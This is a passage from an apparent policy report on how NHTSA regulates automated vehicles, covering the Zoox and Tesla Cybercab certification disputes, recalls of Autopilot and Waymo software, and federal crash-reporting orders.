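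NHTSA explained in 2020 why it was not yet writing a driving standard. It would first need to know which aspect of driving to measure and what level to require, which would take a lot of research. If it chose the wrong measure, developers might design for the test and neglect something more important, while the public felt safer than it should. A poor standard could also hold back better technology.

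NHTSA did propose a way to divide up the problem. An ADS has to sense its surroundings, recognise what is there, plan a response and carry it out. For example, when a cyclist is approaching a parked van at dusk, the sensors pick up a shape, the software identifies it as a cyclist, the planner sets a lower speed in case the cyclist swings out around the van, and the controls apply the brakes. NHTSA suggested that each function might eventually have its own standards, which would apply only to vehicles with an ADS.

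The last function is the easiest to test, since it is close to what the brake standard already measures. Recognition is harder to test because someone has to decide which cyclists to use, in what light and at what distance, and how many the system may miss. Planning is harder still, because two sensible drivers might treat the same cyclist differently. London and Danks raised this objection, and NHTSA did not claim to have an answer to it. NHTSA considered adding rules about how developers analyse and reduce risk during design, but compliance with those rules would be a process claim, which is hard to check from outside.

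Part of NHTSA's argument for waiting no longer holds. In 2020, nobody could buy a vehicle with an ADS in the United States, and NHTSA expected the technology to stay in testing for several more years. Waymo's taxis now run daily, so there is plenty of driving to study, but choosing what to measure is still difficult.

### Zoox: from certificate to exemption

Amazon-owned Zoox makes a robotaxi that can drive in either direction and has no driving controls. On 30 June 2022, Zoox certified that the vehicle met all applicable FMVSS, and announced this soon afterwards. Other companies with such vehicles had sought exemptions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the short report that closed the case three years later, called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicle instead.

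On 6 September 2022, NHTSA sent Zoox a special order, a formal demand for information about the certificate. The reply from Zoox (2022), though heavily redacted, is a rare public account of how a company certifies a car without manual controls. Zoox classified the vehicle as a passenger car and listed the standards for that class. It then decided which of their requirements applied to its design and gave those to its engineers.

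Most of the testing seems to have been conventional. Zoox assessed 20 standards with NHTSA's procedures as written and four with minor changes. For three more it devised its own way of operating the controls and otherwise followed the official test. It hired many of the same laboratories that NHTSA uses. Zoox had told NHTSA that it was going to certify, and had invited officials to visit and see how it did so.

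Rules that seemed to require particular hardware or a manual control were harder to deal with. Zoox looked at the safety purpose of each rule and at how NHTSA had treated new technology before. In 1999, for example, NHTSA reviewed a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted by itself. The car did not meet the literal wording of a rule on starting engines, but NHTSA read the rule according to its purpose and let the maker certify. In 2016, NHTSA accepted that a car could meet a rule that the brake must "be depressed" by applying the brake itself.

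These precedents support Zoox's view that NHTSA reads old rules flexibly. They support the certificate less strongly, because in each one the maker got its interpretation from NHTSA, whereas Zoox relied on its own. The legal argument also depends a good deal on details that Zoox kept confidential. The public copy of its letter omits the specific answer on how Zoox decided which standards applied.

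NHTSA was not satisfied and opened an audit query on 3 March 2023. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), it wanted to know how far the certificate depended on test procedures that Zoox had developed "unilaterally" and on Zoox's decisions that certain standards did not apply. Officials later inspected two of the vehicles. In December 2024, almost two and a half years after Zoox's certification, NHTSA sent the company a report of its findings, including multiple apparent failures to comply with the standards.

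In June 2025 the company changed course. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) asked for permission to use the vehicles to demonstrate a robotaxi service. On 4 August NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the audit query. It required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied with all applicable FMVSS. NHTSA also limited the exemption to listed vehicles and barred Zoox from selling them or charging for rides. The exemption excluded certain vehicles from the 2023 model year, which Zoox had by then taken off public roads.

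Enforcement eliminated a doubtful certificate, but it took more than three years, and some of the vehicles were on public roads in the meantime. The delay probably mattered little with Zoox, since the investigation covered only 64 vehicles. A company with thousands could have built a business on the certificate before NHTSA finished. NHTSA also settled the case without deciding whether Zoox's interpretation of the standards was lawful, so another company could try the same argument.

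Zoox then applied for an exemption that would let it charge passengers. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March 2026 and took comments until 10 April. NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes and protecting occupants in a crash. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. To grant it, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, and that the standards would otherwise keep it off the market. Smart Cities Dive describes the exemption as the first of its kind for paid rides.

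The exemption also gives NHTSA some control over how the vehicles drive. Zoox needs "Operational Authorizations" from NHTSA, which can expand them as the technology matures. Zoox must report additional information about events such as crashes and vehicles stopping where they shouldn't. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Reuters that the vehicle's equipment performed better than the standards required, but that NHTSA still wanted to be sure the driving system worked properly. He said NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if major safety problems appear (Aletihad, 2026).

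Because Zoox needed permission to leave out things like wipers and a brake pedal, NHTSA could attach conditions about Zoox's software. A competitor can avoid those conditions by keeping a steering wheel that nobody uses. How closely the federal government supervises the driving therefore depends on the car's equipment, which is a poor guide to how well it drives.

### Tesla and the missing brake pedal

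Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified it without an exemption and began paid rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine, among other things, whether Tesla decided that certain standards did not apply. Tesla had only a small number in service at first but told NHTSA it planned to add more vehicles and cities.

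Tesla has a commercial reason to avoid an exemption. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions of Cybercabs, but an exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 a year, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* explains. The limit would not have stopped the launch, since 1,000 vehicles is well below it. But Tesla would have had to apply and wait for an answer first, and NHTSA could have attached conditions like Zoox's.

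Tesla says publicly that the Cybercab complies and needs no exemption. Lars Moravy, its engineering chief, told investors that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about its plans for years and had "a great relationship" with Morrison, but he did not go as far as saying that the two were in lockstep. In April, Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reported that Tesla had engineered the car to comply with updated standards that allow such designs. But NHTSA did not propose updating the brake standard until June, and the old rule was still in force when the service began.

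That rule is one sentence in FMVSS No. 135: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." No one outside Tesla has seen a foot control in the Cybercab. The missing accelerator is allowed, since NHTSA confirmed to trade journalist Jason Cannon's publication that no FMVSS requires one (Cannon, 2026, *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). On 10 September, NHTSA followed the audit query with a special order containing 21 requests, several of which concern how Tesla might have got around the foot-control requirement.

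Tesla may have fitted controls temporarily. NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the car with detachable controls, and whether Tesla relied on them to certify it. If so, Tesla must explain how it can legally remove them, because federal law prohibits companies from disabling required safety equipment. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) notes that the order does not establish that Tesla did any of this.

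Another possibility is that Tesla judged the sentence inapplicable. The statute requires compliance only with applicable standards, and under self-certification the maker is the first to decide which ones apply. Tesla may have reasoned that the rule requires a foot control so that a driver can brake, and that this requirement doesn't apply to the Cybercab because it has no driver. The stopping distances would still apply, but Tesla could show by some other method that the car meets them. It could then certify the car without claiming that it has a pedal.

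Tesla has not said publicly that this is its argument. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects it to be, because NHTSA's special order asks Tesla which standards it thinks do not apply to a car without a driver. In the same order, NHTSA reminded Tesla that no maker can certify compliance with the foot-control rule unless the vehicle has a foot-operated brake.

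The argument is good as policy but looks weaker as law. A pedal is useless in a car that nobody will drive, and NHTSA itself wants to stop requiring it. But the sentence makes no exception for driverless cars, and NHTSA named the brake pedal as required equipment in the same 2020 notice that freed makers from its test procedures. NHTSA would also have little need to amend the rule for vehicles without manual controls if the rule did not already apply to them. In June, the law firm Sidley warned manufacturers in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the existing requirements would apply until a final rule took effect. Tesla could still cite the flexible readings that Zoox relied on, and a court might find them persuasive.

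If a maker may set aside any rule whose purpose it considers irrelevant, whether about brakes or anything else, the public learns much less from its certificate. The label certifies compliance with all applicable standards but does not list those the maker has decided to ignore. Zoox and NHTSA spent years disputing whether a maker may do this, over a few dozen vehicles, and most riders would have had no idea they disagreed.

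NHTSA does have strong powers to investigate. It ordered Tesla to list each requirement that the company considered inapplicable and to fully justify its position. It also demanded any information suggesting that the vehicles do not comply, including results from tests that Tesla regards as invalid. This demand is useful because a company that only has to support its certificate will naturally pick favourable evidence. A responsible officer must swear that the answers are complete and accurate, and Tesla risks penalties of up to $139 million if they are not.

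The public has learned very little from this. Tesla had until 30 September to reply, but it asked for eight more weeks and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla answered, but its public filing consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported the filing on 6 November, and by early December there was no public sign of an outcome. Some of the test data may well contain trade secrets, but it is harder to see why Tesla's reading of a public regulation should be a trade secret. Zoox had at least published the outline of its legal argument.

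Axios suggests that Tesla is betting either that its interpretation will survive or that the rules will change before the disagreement has any consequences. A new rule might not help with the cars Tesla has already built, because the statute requires a vehicle to meet the standards in force on its date of manufacture. Tesla began production in February 2026, according to EVwire, months before NHTSA even proposed to drop the pedal requirement. NHTSA could decide not to pursue a breach of a rule it has since abolished. It is also planning a rule that would let its head extend an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect, according to its summary of policy changes. That would give Tesla a way to legalise the early cars, though they would then count as exempt vehicles.

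The problem may become harder to fix once customers own Cybercabs. Tesla aims to deliver the first ones by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and it can't add a brake pedal with a software update. Zoox told NHTSA in 2022 that it could deal with any safety concern quickly and completely because it would keep all its vehicles. Tesla could say the same about its own robotaxi fleet, but not about cars it has sold.

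### New rules for equipment, and the first work on driving

When NHTSA opened the Cybercab investigation, it said it had begun eight rulemakings over the past year to adapt the standards to automated vehicles, on subjects such as brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. It added that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes the rulemakings.

The proposals NHTSA has published so far would remove requirements for equipment that helps a human driver, but only for vehicles that will never have one. In March 2026, for example, it proposed in the Federal Register that vehicles without manual controls should no longer need a display showing which gear they are in. Another Federal Register proposal would drop the requirement for these vehicles to have systems that wipe or defrost the windscreen. NHTSA expects no harm to safety, since those systems help a driver see out and these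 vehicles have no driver. Makers could still fit them.

The June 2026 brake proposal follows the same reasoning, but it would also affect ordinary cars by removing the requirement for a friction-type parking brake. NHTSA (2026) gave the public 30 more days to comment after a law firm asked for an extension.

These changes would largely remove the need for the arguments that Zoox and Tesla made, because the standard would no longer require a pedal and a maker could certify a car without one. The changes would not require any test of how the software drives.

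Work on that has barely begun. NHTSA's first steps are a rulemaking on assessing ADS performance (RIN 2127-AM99) and a consortium called A2SCEND. As of late June 2026, NHTSA had yet to propose a performance standard, Sidley noted. It has also withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles, according to the law firm Crowell (2026). Manufacturers, fleet operators and companies that integrate driving systems could all have taken part. Companies with the most to hide could have stayed away, but the programme would have let NHTSA review some driving systems before it had a standard for them.

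The order in which NHTSA finishes its rules could therefore matter a good deal. A company now needs an exemption to leave out the pedals lawfully, and NHTSA can use that exemption to supervise the driving. Once the equipment rules change, a company will be able to certify such a vehicle without one. If no driving standard exists by then, NHTSA will have given up the conditions it now imposes on Zoox and will have only its powers to act after something goes wrong.

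## Investigations and recalls: how fast faults are corrected after release

No federal standard covers how a car drives itself, so US regulation of driving software depends mainly on correcting faults after release. NHTSA's power to require these corrections comes from the statute's definition of safety, under which a vehicle must perform in a way that protects the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. A maker that learns of a safety defect must tell NHTSA and the owners and provide a free remedy. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, but it must let the maker respond first and may then have to defend the order in court.

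This power extends to behaviour that no rule mentions. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, another developer of driverless cars, after crashes in Texas. According to the law firm Covington (2026), NHTSA questioned whether the software could competently change lanes and respond to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking the lane.

A defect is harder to prove than a breach of a standard. If a car takes too long to stop in the brake test, it fails, and NHTSA does not have to show that the extra distance is dangerous. To prove a defect, NHTSA has to gather evidence that a risk exists and is unreasonable, and the statute does not say how much risk is too much. The maker can usually keep selling the product while NHTSA gathers that evidence.

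### From complaint to remedy

An investigation can begin with owner complaints, company crash reports or a formal petition. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging, with links to three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

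If the problem looks serious, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the maker for information and looks for a pattern. It can then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which may involve testing vehicles and comparing them with competitors' models. This is the final stage, which the Autopilot investigation reached in 2022, and NHTSA usually decides within a year whether to seek a recall or close the case (Fortune, 2022). In a recall, the maker files a report describing the defect and the remedy, then reports quarterly how many vehicles it has fixed. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy works, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

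Most of these steps have no firm deadline. In 2022, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of about 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking. It closed the case about four years later, in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

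### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road. In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation because Teslas using Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, some with their lights flashing and cones or flares around them. The case then went through every stage of NHTSA's process.

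| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | August 2021 to 8 June 2022 | About 10 months |
| Engineering analysis, up to the recall | 8 June 2022 to 12 December 2023 | 18 months |
| Recall to the start of the recall query | 12 December 2023 to 25 April 2024 | 4½ months |
| Recall query | From 25 April 2024 | No published outcome after 31 months |

The recall therefore came about 28 months after the first investigation opened. NHTSA had a lot of evidence to examine. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency's summary closing the engineering analysis, covers 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489, for example because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 111, the driver had accidentally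 switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how inattentive many of the drivers were. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers almost 140 metres in that time, about twice the stopping distance the brake standard allows. Yet in 82 percent of the incidents where NHTSA could check, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

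NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate for Autopilot because Tesla's cars mostly reported only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA instead looked at how the crashes happened and compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also objected that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control.

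NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined a capable system with weak checks on the driver, and that this led to misuse Tesla could have foreseen. No Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard specified how to keep a driver's attention, so a regulator that could enforce only written standards would have had no basis to act on this fault.

People continued to die in these crashes during the investigation. NHTSA counted 13 fatal frontal crashes, and four came from reports it collected between August 2022 and August 2023, after the engineering analysis had begun. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Virginia hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA found that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

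An earlier recall might not have prevented that crash, because it is unclear how well the remedy works. Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, and it covered 2,031,220 cars. The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings and changes meant to show drivers more clearly which features were on. By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 98.8 percent of the cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

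NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened a query into the recall, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the software update, none with a reported injury. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. In preliminary tests with the camera covered, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

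Tesla had issued other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall. If a maker fixes a defect through an ordinary update, it does not have to publicly admit the defect, and NHTSA gets no quarterly figures on the repair. The update may protect drivers as well as a recall would, but people outside the company cannot easily check.

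NHTSA sent Tesla questions on 7 May 2024, with answers due by 1 July, and later extended the deadline for some attachments to 4 September. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a decision, so the check on the remedy had lasted longer than the investigation that led to the recall.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall over school buses went much faster, at least at first. The details come mostly from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's system predicted other road users' behavior. The system already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm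 out.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. All 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to the notice that opened the investigation (NHTSA (2025)), or roughly 16 million miles over those eight weeks. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

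NHTSA had already opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo in October, after video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Waymo's filing does not make clear how much of the company's speed came from its own monitoring and how much from NHTSA's pressure.

On 2 December Waymo decided to hold a recall, and it filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car received the update. A recall filed after the cars have already been updated still puts the defect and the remedy on public record, which gives NHTSA something specific to check later.

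The Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. The district documented 19 violations in all, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

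On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and the later incidents may have a different cause. Still, Waymo issued its first fix within eight weeks, and NHTSA took almost another year to begin formally investigating whether it was good enough.

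### Why driverless fleets act faster

Car ownership explains more of the difference between Waymo and Tesla than software updates do, because both companies send updates over the air. Waymo owned every car in the school-bus recall, so it had no other owners to notify, and nobody else could decline the update or switch part of it off. Tesla had to change a feature its customers were used to, and stricter attention checks annoy drivers.

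Waymo also made the driving system and ran the service, so it could see how its cars were behaving, trace the behaviour to a particular release and replace that release. NHTSA spent much of its effort on Autopilot deciding whether the crashes were the fault of the drivers or of a design that encouraged them to stop paying attention. A robotaxi has no driver to blame, so its maker has less room to dispute that the system was at fault.

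A company that runs its own fleet can also narrow the operational design domain before a repair is ready. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down but still drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. By 20 April, before finishing a permanent fix, it had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps across the affected fleet (NHTSA, 2026). A carmaker that has sold its cars can warn the owners about floods, but many will ignore the warning or never read it.

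Waymo did something similar after its cars drove into construction zones on freeways. CBT News describes one case in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, eight more there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo then restricted freeway driving while it looked for the cause. Its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June, the update began on 16 June, and cars started returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026). But by late November Waymo had recalled 4,488 robotaxis over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways again.

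The restriction was the more dependable measure, since it works even when the engineers have misunderstood the fault. But it is expensive, because a robotaxi company loses trips when its cars avoid a road, and the company itself decides when the danger justifies that cost. Waymo's cars were still using freeways five weeks after the first case in Phoenix.

In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles then on public roads after one of them struggled to get through heavy smoke, TTNews reports. A fleet that small is easy to update, so the case mostly shows that a single incident can be enough evidence for a fleet-wide recall. All the vehicles ran the company's software, so any of them might have reacted to smoke the same way. For the same reason, an update can spread a fault through a fleet as quickly as a repair, and Waymo's school-bus problem did come from an ordinary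 update.

NHTSA can also ask for changes without opening a case. That July, its head, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies to stop their cars from obstructing firefighters and other emergency crews, who do not have extra people to move stranded vehicles. The agency planned meetings with developers, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Companies may respond quickly to such a request because they depend on NHTSA for exemptions and new rules, but they have no legal duty to comply.

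### A small agency and a growing workload

Other investigations were slow too, besides the one into Autopilot. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA's defects office was failing to complete investigations within its own target times. The agency's small automation office then lost staff in the federal layoffs of early 2025.

The number of cars on the road can grow a lot during a long investigation. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced Level 2 system, detects when sun glare, fog or dust has blinded its cameras and warns the driver in time. This preliminary evaluation lasted 17 months. NHTSA estimated at the start that it covered 2.4 million vehicles, and the agency's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), repeats that figure. The engineering analysis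 that NHTSA opened the day the evaluation closed covers 3.2 million, including newer models Tesla released in the meantime. If NHTSA finds a defect, about 800,000 more cars will need the remedy than when the investigation began.

Since that analysis began in March 2026, NHTSA has also taken on Avride, the legality of the Cybercab, the petition about school zones and the recall query on Waymo's school-bus fix. A separate investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. The companies can add thousands of vehicles or change their software within weeks, whereas NHTSA has to send questions, wait for replies and examine the evidence. It can set priorities, but some cases then have to wait, and the agency may not know which are the most dangerous until it has investigated them.

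### When a careless certificate pays

If faults are corrected slowly, regulators have to rely more on the threat of punishment. The current civil penalty is up to $27,874 per violation, with a maximum of about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, so the penalty for one false certificate reaches that maximum at about 5,000 vehicles.

A company that cared only about money would issue a false or careless certificate if

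G > p × (F + L),

where G is the gain from certifying, p is the chance of detection, F is the civil penalty and L is what the company pays in compensation and legal costs if somebody finds out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that certifying now instead of waiting for a new rule earns the company $15,000 per vehicle. Liability comes to $5,000 per vehicle, NHTSA always imposes the maximum penalty, and the chance of detection is one half.

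| Vehicles | Gain | Maximum penalty | Liability | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $15m | $27.9m | $5m | $16.4m | No |
| 5,000 | $75m | $139.4m | $25m | $82.2m | No |
| 20,000 | $300m | $139.4m | $100m | $119.7m | Yes |

The penalty deters the small company but not the large one. In the last case the certificate would be profitable even if detection were certain, because the $300 million gain exceeds the combined penalty and liability of $239.4 million. Delay weakens deterrence further, since the company earns the money immediately and pays years later. The actual penalty may also be far below the maximum. For example, Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.

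The calculation changes if no repair can make the vehicles legal and the company has to scrap them. If each of the 20,000 cost $30,000 to build, scrapping them would add $600 million to the bill and raise the expected cost to about $420 million, so certifying them would no longer be profitable. The prospect of a recall can therefore deter a company from certifying a car without a required brake pedal far more than the fine does.

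Recalls of driving software are different because an update costs very little per car. Such updates let Waymo repair its fleet in a few weeks, but they also reduce what a developer risks by releasing software before it has finished testing. Fines add little deterrence. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't cover how the software drives, so a driving defect doesn't make it false. A defect alone doesn't incur a civil penalty either, though the maker risks one if it hides the defect, reports it late or fails to remedy it. A developer that tests too little but recalls promptly therefore has to worry mainly about lawsuits, lost customers and state officials who can take its cars off the road.

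## Crash-reporting orders: what regulators and the public can see

NHTSA can investigate only the faults it knows about, and before 2021 it often learned of them late. Its older "early warning" rules covered deaths and injuries only after somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect. Carmakers filed those reports quarterly and did not identify which cars had automated driving or Level 2 systems. In June 2021 the agency issued its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes soon after learning of them. The order does not require approval before a vehicle goes on the road, but it lets NHTSA learn of crashes much sooner. AAMVA, the licensing agencies' association, calls the order the only mechanism of its kind now operating.

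### Who must report, and which crashes count

NHTSA served the first order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The companies included carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as the chip maker Nvidia. The current list has 106 companies. Car owners and independent dealers don't have to report crashes, and neither does a new developer until NHTSA adds it to the list.

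A crash must be reported only if the automated system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second rule, a manufacturer could treat a crash as manually driven if a Level 2 car drifted towards a barrier and the system switched itself off when the driver grabbed the wheel, four seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also counts the system as engaged if someone tried to switch it on and it did not turn on.

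The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, wants to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. NHTSA kept 30 seconds to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about which is in control. A car at 100 km/h covers more than 800 metres in that time, so the rule certainly includes some crashes that the system did not cause. NHTSA can set those aside after reading the reports, which is easier than finding crashes that nobody reported.

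The order defines a crash broadly. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a van, the robotaxi's operator may have to report the crash even though nothing touched the robotaxi.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The second, in 2023, gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third went further, and the table compares it with the original version, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021).

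| | Original order, June 2021 | Third amendment, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away, or any involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck; a tow-away counts only if the vehicle has an ADS |
| Deadline for these | One day after the company learns of the crash, with an update on the tenth day | Five days, with an update the next month if there is important new information |
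| Other ADS crashes | All of them, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Other Level 2 crashes | No report | No report |
| Months with nothing to report | Company confirms this | No report |
| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both report | Usually one reports |

NHTSA explains the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly notable crash. These are reasonable grounds, although the last depends on companies continuing to do so voluntarily.

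The narrower list of crashes has a more lasting effect. If a Level 2 car slides off a wet road into a ditch and needs a tow truck, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, its maker no longer has to report the crash. The Autopilot investigation included many crashes on slippery roads, so this type of crash can point to a defect. The $1,000 threshold is easier to defend because it mostly removes cases in which another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi.

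The order does not cover dangerous behaviour unless it ends in a crash. NHTSA learned of Waymo's school-bus violations, for example, by other routes. Some commenters asked the agency to add near-misses, but it declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) because of the extra work for companies. A near-miss is also harder to define than a crash, since two companies will usually agree on whether a car hit something.

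### The order's legal status at the end of 2026

NHTSA issued the third amendment on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June 2025. The duty to report lasts three years from the date of issue, until April 2028, unless the agency changes it first.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal agency's request for information unless it carries a valid approval number from the White House budget office. The budget office approved the collection of crash reports for three years on 6 March 2023. In early March 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* proposed to extend what it called a currently approved collection. By late May the agency was asking for "reinstatement" of a previously approved one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. A company accused of failing to report during such a gap might use the lapse as a defence,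 although the order itself remained in place.

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, written while the one-day deadline still applied, said the agency would publish a proposal that November. In May 2026 the rule was still at the planning stage.

The difference matters because NHTSA can change an order by issuing a new one, but to make or repeal a regulation it has to publish a proposal and consider comments. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also thinks a duty of this size belongs in a regulation, since Level 2 systems were available in about half of new vehicles by model year 2025. But the trade group wants to remove Level 2 from the reporting duty altogether, arguing that the driver is in control and NHTSA has other sources of information. NHTSA refused, saying that Level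 2 reports had informed "numerous" investigations.

The two sides also disagree about the cost. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking two hours, at a total labour cost of about $2.4 million. The Alliance objects that companies must examine every crash they hear about to decide whether it qualifies, and that manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early warning rules in 2018–2022. The objection is fair, but even two hours on each of 18,000 crashes would cost about $4.5 million at NHTSA's rates, a small sum in a market with more than 15 million new vehicle sales a year. The Alliance's stronger objection is that nobody has tried to measure the safety benefit.

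### Crashes the company never hears about

The reporting period starts when a company has "notice" of a crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. A company does not have to report a crash it never hears about.

How much a company learns about a crash depends largely on the type of vehicle. A robotaxi has many sensors and is part of a fleet its operator monitors, so the operator usually learns of a crash quickly and in detail. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners. Some send crash data to the manufacturer by radio link (telemetry), but others send little or none, and the manufacturer may then depend on the owner to report the crash and mention that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry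 may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

Manufacturers can take weeks to learn of fatal crashes involving their own systems. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, when investigators called a month later. Ford was collecting data from its cars at the time to evaluate the system, but it had not designed the programme to transmit crash data.

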